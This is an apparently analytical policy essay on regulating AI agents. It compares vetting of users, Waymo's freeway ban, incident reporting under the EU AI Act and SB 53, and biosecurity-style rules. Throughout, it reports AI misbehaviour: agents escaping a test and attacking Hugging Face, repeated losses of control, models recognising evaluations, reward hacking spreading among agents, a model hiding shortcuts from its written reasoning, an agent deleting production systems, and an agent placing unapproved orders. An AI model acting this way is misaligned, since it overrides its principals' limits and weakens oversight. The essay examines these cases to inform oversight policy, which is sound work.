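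Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one involved a Fable or Mythos model. In that case, someone illicitly used a model's output to train another. This is somewhat encouraging, but the low number can't be credited to vetting alone. The models were new, had stronger safeguards and, in the case of Mythos, had few users, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

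### False declarations and stolen accounts

OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Even genuine credentials can be misleading. Anthropic described an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access, and real payments would look like good evidence of an honest purpose.

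A criminal can also avoid vetting by stealing an approved user's account. In another case from the same report, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Vetting the key's owner would not have stopped them.

Developers have responded by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI has required individual members to have a physical security key since October 1, 2026. Anthropic's API keys for Defense Access currently expire within seven days, and the company will stop accepting them on December 15. A seven-day limit would have ended the three-week theft within a week, unless the thief could obtain a new key.

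### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier at Anthropic and, with a few exceptions, at OpenAI. This limit most affects those who study how attacks work. In OpenAI's August test, Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The test used only advanced requests, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defense, but a skilled researcher working alone gets almost none of what Red offers.

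The developers also decide who gets access. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an early Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). When an individual fails OpenAI's identity check, its support staff can't tell them which checks caused the result and can't overrule it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps an honest researcher with incomplete paperwork but also gives a dishonest one more attempts.

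The developers publish so little about their decisions that it is hard to know how often they make the wrong one. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic first shared Mythos, started with about 50 participants. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) reports that Google had more than 650 partners when it launched Fairwind. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable total, and none of the three seems to have published how many applicants it refused or how many members it removed for misuse.

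Outsiders can't tell from the available information on removals whether the vetting is too strict or too lax. OpenAI has apologized for a technical error in its verification process that led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue, but it doesn't say how many. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, but that total covers all types of violations and users.

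### Models that anyone can download

All of these checks depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use it without an account, and nobody can withdraw their access. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) says that until recently an agent needed one of the strongest closed models to carry out a penetration test by itself, but cites newer research in which small models that people can run on their own machines achieve competitive results.

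A case in Mali shows how little an account ban can do in this situation. Someone who was probably a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the account interrupted the design work but did not affect the finished platform, which ran on local models.

Supporters can answer that vetting still gives defenders time. Flynn describes early access as an "adaptation window" in which defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. This argument is good as long as the closed models are well ahead and defenders repair their software quickly. It also means that vetting helps only temporarily for any given ability.

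Cloud companies could vet customers who rent chips to run a downloaded model, but a small model may not need rented chips. Nobody can restrict access to such a model once it is published. Before then, the developer has no users to vet, so it has to decide whether to restrict access based on what the model can do.

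## Rules triggered by what a system has done

Vetting users can keep some dangerous people away from a model, but it doesn't stop an agent from doing harm its user never asked for. A rule triggered by behavior can respond to that harm because it depends on what the system did, regardless of who was using it. Regulators already oversee driverless cars partly in this way. The cars are a useful comparison because, like AI agents, they take a long series of actions with nobody approving each one.

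### Crash reports, recalls and permits

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for car safety, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated cars, including those caused by someone else. Outsiders can study these reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis, takes its crash counts from them.

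If a pattern of behavior suggests a defect, the company recalls the cars. A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update, and every car with the defect needs it, including those that haven't shown the behavior.

The state's strongest tool is the permit a company needs from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can carry passengers without a driver. The state can narrow or withdraw the permit when the cars behave badly. Rules approved in April 2026 added milder responses, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can now cite the company for a car's traffic violation. Emergency officials can also tell a company to get its cars out of an area within two minutes, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit if it doesn't comply.

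### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. One rider wrote in a post that the car had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it (quoted in SFist, 2026). Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's June recall filing described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones.

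Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On November 11, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after incidents in May, and that Waymo had made corrections. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and the DMV has set no date for a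 decision.

Waymo answered that the episodes on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV had the better argument about whether they were isolated. Three cars entered the same closure on the same day, which is what we would expect from cars that share software. If one Waymo enters a work zone by mistake, the next one running the same program in the same conditions probably will too, whereas a human driver may well not repeat the previous driver's mistake.

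Waymo's overall safety record is still very good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 1,026 expected crashes (841 ÷ 0.82) and 185 actual ones. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its opinion about blame doesn't affect the comparison.

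An independent study found a smaller but still large benefit. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

These figures don't contradict the DMV. A car that drives among construction workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, and an average over all roads can hide a fault that appears on only one kind of road. The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant software changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the record.

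The DMV acted within a week of the November incidents, and before anyone was hurt. It also acted narrowly, since Waymo can still give its half a million rides a week on city streets. But the corrections made after May had not worked, and nobody found out until more cars had driven into work zones.

Much of the evidence came from people outside the company. Riders posted videos, and the Highway Patrol was on the scene. An agent that works on a company's computers has no such witnesses, so rules for agents depend much more on what companies report about themselves.

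### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

| Harm | Deadline after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
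| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

These are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. Complying could be difficult with an agent, because its memory may change every time someone uses it.

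The word "indirectly" matters because people often act on an agent's output. If a hiring agent's rankings lead a recruiter to reject applicants because of their age, the case still falls within the definition, even though the recruiter took part in the decision.

However, the duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it depends first on the agent's intended purpose and only then on its behavior. An agent sold for an unlisted purpose could do enormous damage without its provider having to report it under Article 73. The duty will also have little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk uses start to apply.

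Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights outside the company's control.

### Critical safety incidents under SB 53

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, the same period that US biosecurity policy allows a scientist who has halted a dangerous experiment. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident:

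- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

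Only the last of these can apply before serious harm has happened. All four also depend on the law's compute threshold, so an incident with a smaller model doesn't count, however much damage it causes.

A case soon fell outside the definition. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported it.

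Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and these agents broke into computers. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting on its own had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

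In November the state sued OpenAI under its general unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In its complaint, the state alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding the details.

The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, but if the figure of 80 is right, it strongly supports a lower reporting threshold. California obtained the figure by investigating after a major attack, and a duty to report every loss of control would have revealed it earlier. The DMV, by contrast, could act merely because cars were in the wrong place. If it had needed to wait for a death or injury, Waymo's cars would probably still be on California's freeways.

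### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed *n* sessions without a failure. If each session fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we can set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

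The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean sessions the rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 30,000 it could be as high as one in 10,000. At that lower rate, an agent handling a million sessions a day would fail about 100 times a day.

Rare disasters require a very large number of trials. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show it was at least as safe. Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, but their software has changed along the way, so even a perfect record over those miles would not be a record of the current version.

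The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but those of the three cars on Route 101 were not. Agents that share a model are likely to share its mistakes, so ten thousand sessions without a failure on similar tasks may provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent trials.

### What a monitor finds

A company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. If its agents run a million sessions, people can't read them all, so an automatic monitor, often another AI system, has to choose which ones they read. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

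Suppose that 100 of the million sessions are harmful, and that the monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones by mistake:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged sessions (about 0.9%) are harmful. Checking every flagged session at six minutes each would take people about 1,000 hours. Harmful sessions are so rare that even a good monitor, with a small error rate on harmless sessions, raises far more false alarms than real ones.

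Catching the five harmful sessions that the monitor misses would hardly change the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to almost 9%. A second monitor with the first monitor's original error rates could narrow the flagged sessions to about 190, of which 90 would be harmful. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on similar models.

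A reporting rule must specify whether a flag or a confirmed harm triggers it. If flags triggered reports, more than 99% of them would concern harmless sessions, and officials would struggle to find the rest. If only confirmed harms count, a company can delay reporting by leaving flags unread, because the deadlines run from when it becomes aware of or discovers an incident. US export rules treat willful avoidance of facts as knowledge. Lawmakers could apply the same standard here, so that the deadline starts when a company ignores its own warnings.

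### Why a good record can mislead

Some of an agent's record comes from tests, which models can often recognize. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each transcript came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents doing tasks than on ordinary chats.

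That experiment asked the models directly whether they were being tested, but newer measurements in *The Evaluation Differential* found signs that models recognized tests even when nobody asked. A regulator can therefore no longer assume that a system that behaves well in many tests will also behave well in deployment.

An agent's behavior can also depend on the agents around it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

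Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a server, and the study doesn't show that agents would copy an attack. But the result is still a problem for any rule that clears agents one at a time, because an agent with an excellent record alone could start misbehaving soon after it joins a team. The result also undermines the 3/*n* bound, because one failure can cause many others.

Penalties can make a record less reliable too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working out an answer. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts discussed in the notes would have shown a large improvement and left out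 this increase.

Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Regulators could create the same problem by punishing companies for every bad thought a monitor finds in an agent's notes, because developers would then have a reason to train models to leave such thoughts out.

METR (2026) weighed a large body of such evidence in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

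METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR therefore agreed largely because of a judgment about the models' capability. That judgment will have to change as the models improve, even if no misbehavior is recorded.

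### What only real use reveals

Behavior is the only evidence of what an agent does with its actual permissions. In December 2025, Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service, according to *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026). Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI. If Amazon is right, the case for watching behavior is even stronger, because testing the model would not have revealed a mistake in the access controls around it.

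Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would clearly require a report of an outage like this. Programming isn't a listed high-risk use, the service came back, and apparently no one was injured. Other companies with similar access controls could have learned from such a report.

Behavior can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in February 2026, an agent published an article attacking a volunteer on a software project who had turned down its contribution. A capability test would not have singled this agent out, because any language model can write such an article. Its intended use would not have either, since that was presumably to contribute software.

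When harm is small and reversible, waiting for it to happen before stepping in can be the best policy. Anthropic learned from its vending machine's losses on metal cubes, and a full safety assessment beforehand would probably have cost more than the cubes. Waiting also suits many office agents whose worst likely mistake is a badly scheduled meeting.

Other people can learn from such mistakes only if the record stays with the agent. In *AI Agents*, Shamir (2024) describes a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs, which could include their history of incidents. A customer could check an agent's past before connecting it to an account. But an agent can keep its ID after its provider replaces the model, so the ID would have to specify which model, tools and permissions each part of the record refers to.

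### The first catastrophe

Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are tolerable. If an agent has completed a million sessions without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be three in a million by the 3/*n* rule. If a disaster means a mistaken refund of $50, the expected loss is at most a small fraction of a cent per session. If it means $1 billion in damage, SB 53's figure for a catastrophe, the expected loss could be as high as $3,000 per session. The true rate may be far lower, but a million sessions without a disaster aren't enough to show that.

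Regulators can do better by acting on warning signs, as the DMV did. For AI agents, these signs include the attack on Hugging Face and, if California's figure is right, the 80 losses of control. A lower reporting threshold would reveal more of them, but that helps only if agents fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, or that has never had access to anything dangerous, might give no warning.

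Some harm also can't be reversed. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that agents can place orders and execute transactions that nobody can undo, and that there may be no clearly defined "safe state" to return to after someone presses the stop button the AI Act requires. The DMV could take Waymo's cars off the freeway after they drove into a work zone and left the workers unharmed, but no regulator can recall a dangerous file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

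An agent may have a clean record until it causes its first catastrophe, so a rule triggered by bad behavior could apply too late to prevent it. Earlier oversight has to be based on what people can know beforehand, such as what the agent can do or which accounts it can access.

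## One agent under each set of rules

In this invented example, a university in the EU buys an office assistant in January. The assistant is an agent that can read files, write documents and send email. The seller is a small company that runs the agent on its own servers, using a model that another company trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The seller advertises the assistant for general office work but clearly excludes hiring and student admissions in all its materials.

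In March, the finance office gives the agent an account for buying supplies. University policy requires a person to approve every order over €200, and the office writes this into the agent's instructions. The account accepts orders of up to €10,000. In May, the chemistry department has the agent rank applicants for a research job. In June, an accountant reads the logs and finds 60 orders over €200 that nobody approved, worth €38,000 in total.

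Compute thresholds, the EU's intended-purpose rules and incident rules already exist, and we can assume that the EU's postponed high-risk duties have started. The other two rules need adapting to agents. One copies the catch-all clauses in export control and covers an agent with an unlisted purpose if the seller or the university knows that someone plans to use it for something dangerous, or if the authorities have told them so. The other copies the 2026 US biology policy and covers an agent if someone is trying to produce a listed outcome with it, if it produces one, or if there is a substantial risk that it will, provided the consequences could be serious. The listed outcomes might be spending money without approval, gaining access that nobody granted and evading monitoring.

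| | January: purchase | March: purchasing account | May: ranking applicants | June: unapproved orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Covers the model in the EU but not in California | No change | No change | No change |
| Intended purpose | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | High-risk | Still high-risk because of the ranking |
| Export-style catch-all | No | No | Not needed, because hiring is listed | No, because nobody planned the orders |
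| Biology-style definition | No | Perhaps, as a substantial risk | No, because ranking is not a listed outcome | Yes, if the consequences could be serious |
| Incident rule | No | No | Only if the ranking breaks the law, for example by discriminating | Probably not, because the loss is too small |
| Who would have known | The developer knew the compute, and the seller knew the stated purpose | The finance office | The chemistry department | The accountant, and perhaps the seller |

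The agent's classification under the compute threshold never changes, because nothing the university does affects how the developer trained the model. Its classification by intended purpose changes once, when the university uses it to rank job applicants. That use makes the agent high-risk, and because the seller had excluded hiring, the university takes on the provider's duties. The purchasing account doesn't make the agent high-risk, because *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies agents that process invoices and trigger payments as high-risk only if they also judge creditworthiness.

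The biology-style rule might have applied in March if experts had thought the agent was likely to ignore the €200 limit, but the finance office had no reason to consult them. Under the incident rule, the EU's reporting duty arguably now covers the agent's purchasing mistakes too, because the chemists' use of it made it high-risk. If they had never used it, the duty would not have covered even much larger losses from the same account.

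Nobody at the university knew about all four events. The accountant had never heard of the ranking, and the chemists didn't know that the agent could spend money. The seller had a record of everything on its servers, but its contract might forbid its staff to read customers' files.

Rules on germs, pumps and hiring software all leave the first judgment to a scientist, exporter or AI provider who wants to go ahead. But in biology and export control, someone usually has to make that judgment by a certain date, such as when a scientist applies for a grant or a company ships a pump. The university had a date like that only in January, before there was anything to find. In March and May, employees changed the agent's access or purpose in a few minutes, and nobody had decided on the orders that came to light in June.

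### Four devices from biosecurity and export control

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses has no catch-all clause, and adding one would fill a gap. Most companies could still check the list and find that they had no high-risk duties. Regulators could also apply the clause with better evidence than officials have in export control, because a company that hosts an agent can keep records of what the agent does. But copying the export wording would not have helped in the university's case, because officials wrote it for buyers with bad intentions and the university had none.

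If an authority officially notified the university that its agent was making unapproved purchases, the university could no longer say that it hadn't noticed. Notifying the seller would be even more useful, because the seller could change a setting for all its customers at once. But the authority has to know whom to notify. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that organizations give each agent a unique identity, tie it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keep a central register. These steps would help a university find the agent a notice refers to, but they wouldn't help the authority find a university that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

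A duty to stop and report unexpected results is in one way more practical for agents than for viruses. The university can close the purchasing account in a minute and keep using the agent for email, whereas a laboratory that stops work still has the virus. But agents do unexpected things all the time, and most don't matter, so the duty needs an event that people can count, such as an order over €200 with no recorded approval. Software could check for this after every order and alert the finance office and the seller at the same time. Unlike in the EcoHealth case, reporting would then not depend on one interested party.

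As under the 2026 biology policy, an AI authority could require organizations to declare whether their agents do anything on its list, and then audit a random sample of those that answered no.

Suppose 1,000 organizations answer no and 20 of them are wrong. If the authority audits 50, each of the 20 has a 95% chance of not being audited, and the chance that the authority misses all of them is about 0.95^20, or 36%. If it audits 250, or 25%, the maximum under the biology policy, the chance of missing all 20 is below 1%, and it should find about five.

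The auditors would also need to see logs and permissions. The university's central office could honestly declare in January that its agent played no part in hiring, and it might never learn that the chemists used the agent to rank applicants. An auditor who compared the declaration with the logs in June would find the ranking, but would also see the applicants' private information, so the audits would need strict limits.

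### A draft catch-all clause

A clause for agents has to cover harm that nobody planned as well as deliberate misuse. It could read:

> This rule covers any AI agent, whatever its intended purpose. A provider or deployer must suspend the permissions involved and notify the authority within 72 hours if it knows the agent is likely to cause serious harm, either because of how someone is using it or because of what it does without instructions. The provider or deployer counts as knowing this if the authority has told it so, if it is aware of a high probability of such harm, or if it has ignored warning signs.

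This clause rightly imposes nothing on the university in January and March, but it is hard to apply in June. The accountant now knows about the orders, but €38,000 of unwanted supplies may not be serious harm. The university's lawyers could argue that the clause doesn't apply, even though the account would let the agent spend €1 million in a day on 100 orders.

A better clause would separate what the agent has done from what it could do next. It could apply if a provider or deployer knows that *someone is misusing the agent, or that it has acted outside its authority, and its present permissions would allow serious harm*. IMDA similarly lists "unauthorised actions" among the risks of agents, such as an agent not asking for a required approval. With this wording, the clause applies in June. It would not apply if the account had a limit of €200 per order and a small monthly budget, so the university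 has a good reason to set such limits.

The revised clause still has a loophole, because an organization that keeps no logs will see few warning signs and rarely know anything is wrong. To close it, the clause would need a second sentence requiring deployers to record their agents' outside actions and check the records at fixed intervals.

The catch-all clause could also cover far too much. If an agent that can read medical files sends one email to the wrong colleague, it has done something it wasn't authorized to do, and its permissions would allow serious harm. The authority could receive thousands of reports about such emails. One answer is to publish a list of the permissions that count, such as making payments above a certain sum, deleting records or accessing health data. The clause would then depend on a list again, this time of permissions instead of uses.

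A hospital might hire a security tester whose agent breaks into the hospital's own software. That isn't misuse, because the hospital agreed, but the clause should apply if the agent moves on to another company's server. A tester might still worry about how officials would interpret the clause. Happe and colleagues describe the response when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on software for breaking into computers in 2013. Researchers and software companies objected that the controls hindered ordinary work, such as telling colleagues abroad about security flaws. The United States declined to implement the controls as originally written, and they were later narrowed. A clause for agents would need an explicit exception for tests that the system's owner has authorized.

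### Whose knowledge counts?

Officials wrote the biosecurity and export rules for things that, unlike agents, don't choose their own actions and usually take effort to reproduce.

Happe and colleagues point out that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits abuse, while running another copy of an ordinary language model costs very little. Because all the copies run on the same software, if the seller learns that the university's agent ignores the €200 limit, it has good reason to suspect every other customer's agent. It would be fair to treat the seller as warned about all of them. The other customers won't know about the problem until the seller tells them, and if people have downloaded the agent, there may be no list of whom to tell.

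The harder problem is that agents act by themselves. An export official reviewing a pump sale only has to find out what people at the company knew, because the pump doesn't choose its destination. At the university, the agent had both the €200 rule and the details of each order, but no person had looked at them together.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should not depend on whether a program has a state of mind. Today's AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, so if liability required intention, everyone who used these agents might escape liability. Where the law requires intention, Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, they would consider whether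 the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

They justify this by arguing that the usual protection exists for people. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must prove the defendant understood that the messages would frighten others. Otherwise, people might be afraid to say things that are legal. A program has no such freedom to protect, and fear of a trial doesn't make it more cautious, though it might do so for the companies behind it. A seller liable for every foreseeable mistake could withdraw a useful agent, so much depends on how courts interpret reasonable care.

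Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care. The university therefore couldn't reject the orders merely because no employee knew about them. A Connecticut statute that they cite already allows software agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The university might also be liable for supervising its agent badly, and the seller for designing or hosting an unsafe one.

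This approach is convincing about who should pay, but less helpful for a rule with a deadline. The 72 hours in the draft clause need a starting point. A reasonable university would read its logs, but it isn't obvious whether it would read them daily or monthly. Lawmakers would have to choose an interval, and it should probably be shorter for agents that can spend more.

They could instead treat the agent's records as the university's knowledge, much as BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's. If the agent noted that an order needed approval and placed it anyway, the 72 hours would start immediately. The university would then have a strong reason to monitor the agent's notes. But developers would have a reason to train agents to leave such remarks out, and Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests that this training could be effective.

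In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) rely more on the agent's conduct than Ayres and Balkin do. They cite experiments in which agents held on to goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. Both approaches would still attribute an intention to the agent when a legal rule requires one, and neither requires making the agent a legal person.

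Both approaches work best if there is a human to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted or replaced under the law. With an AI agent, there is sometimes no identifiable person in that role. In the university's case, the finance office connected the account, and its staff are easy to find. It would be much harder to find someone who had set up a downloaded agent under a false name.

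A different solution is to build the limits into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws, since agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. That could prevent some harm even if nobody is watching. It might not have prevented the 60 orders, because the €200 limit was the university's own policy and buying glassware is legal.

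### The seven biology categories applied to language models

Some researchers have tried to transfer the biology rules to AI much more directly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, took the seven effects that the US biosecurity advisory board published in 2007 and rewrote them for language models. In shortened form, their version is:

| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
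|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps people produce disinformation, deepfakes or stronger cyberattacks |
| Defeats immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Makes digital systems behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| Survives or spreads more easily | Disguises malicious code or text, and produces it faster than people can control |
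| Infects new hosts | Is cheap enough for many more people to misuse |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes society more dependent on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Develops new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

They conclude that research on language models and generative AI can count as dual-use research of concern, but they don't want to ban it. They recommend that developers test models for deliberate abuse and accidental harm, publish the results, and put hidden watermarks in machine-written text.

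This trigger is much too broad because it covers nearly a whole field instead of a small part of one. Two of the effects rewritten for AI show why. In biology, an experiment can change which hosts a virus infects or how susceptible they are. The AI versions are that models are cheap to copy and that society relies on them, which is true of almost any language model, whatever a particular researcher does.

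Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge several other weaknesses. The biology rules work mainly through government funding, but private companies pay for most large language models. The rules have used phrases such as "highly unlikely but still credible", which scientists can hardly apply. A language model has no specific purpose, so it is difficult to weigh its benefits against its risks. Models are also cheap to build and copy, and developers work in many countries, so someone can do the same work elsewhere. They still think the label would have symbolic value because it would show that politicians take the technology seriously. That may be true, but this symbolic value wouldn't help a regulator decide which agents to inspect.

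The seven effects also describe models, not deployed agents. Using them as criteria would not have singled out the university's assistant in March, because the purchasing account didn't change the model.

Happe and colleagues apply the biology framework more narrowly, to agents that break into computers. They suggest that before developers publish a new security model, review boards could assess how it might spread and help attackers. If a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, researchers would test it only in an isolated environment and would not publish it openly. This proposal is closer to the original purpose of the biology rules because it concentrates on a few dangerous abilities.

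### Classifying by autonomy and permissions

Regulators could also classify agents by how much they do without a person and what they have access to. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels for deciding who is liable for harm. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools it can use. Up to level 3, the user would be mainly responsible. At levels 4 and 5, developers would take on more of the responsibility. The proposal is modeled on British law on self-driving cars, which makes the manufacturer or software developer, instead of the person in the car, responsible for how the car drives itself.

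Interface argues that capability alone doesn't show how much control users keep, and that rules for particular uses are hard to apply to a general-purpose system. It also warns that under its own proposal, users who expect to escape liability may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, so it would keep some responsibility with the user at every level.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define their five levels by the user's role. Applied to the university's purchasing, they would look roughly like this:

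| Level | User's role | How the agent would buy supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It suggests products when staff ask, and staff place the orders |
| 2 | Collaborator | It shares the work with staff, who can take over at any time |
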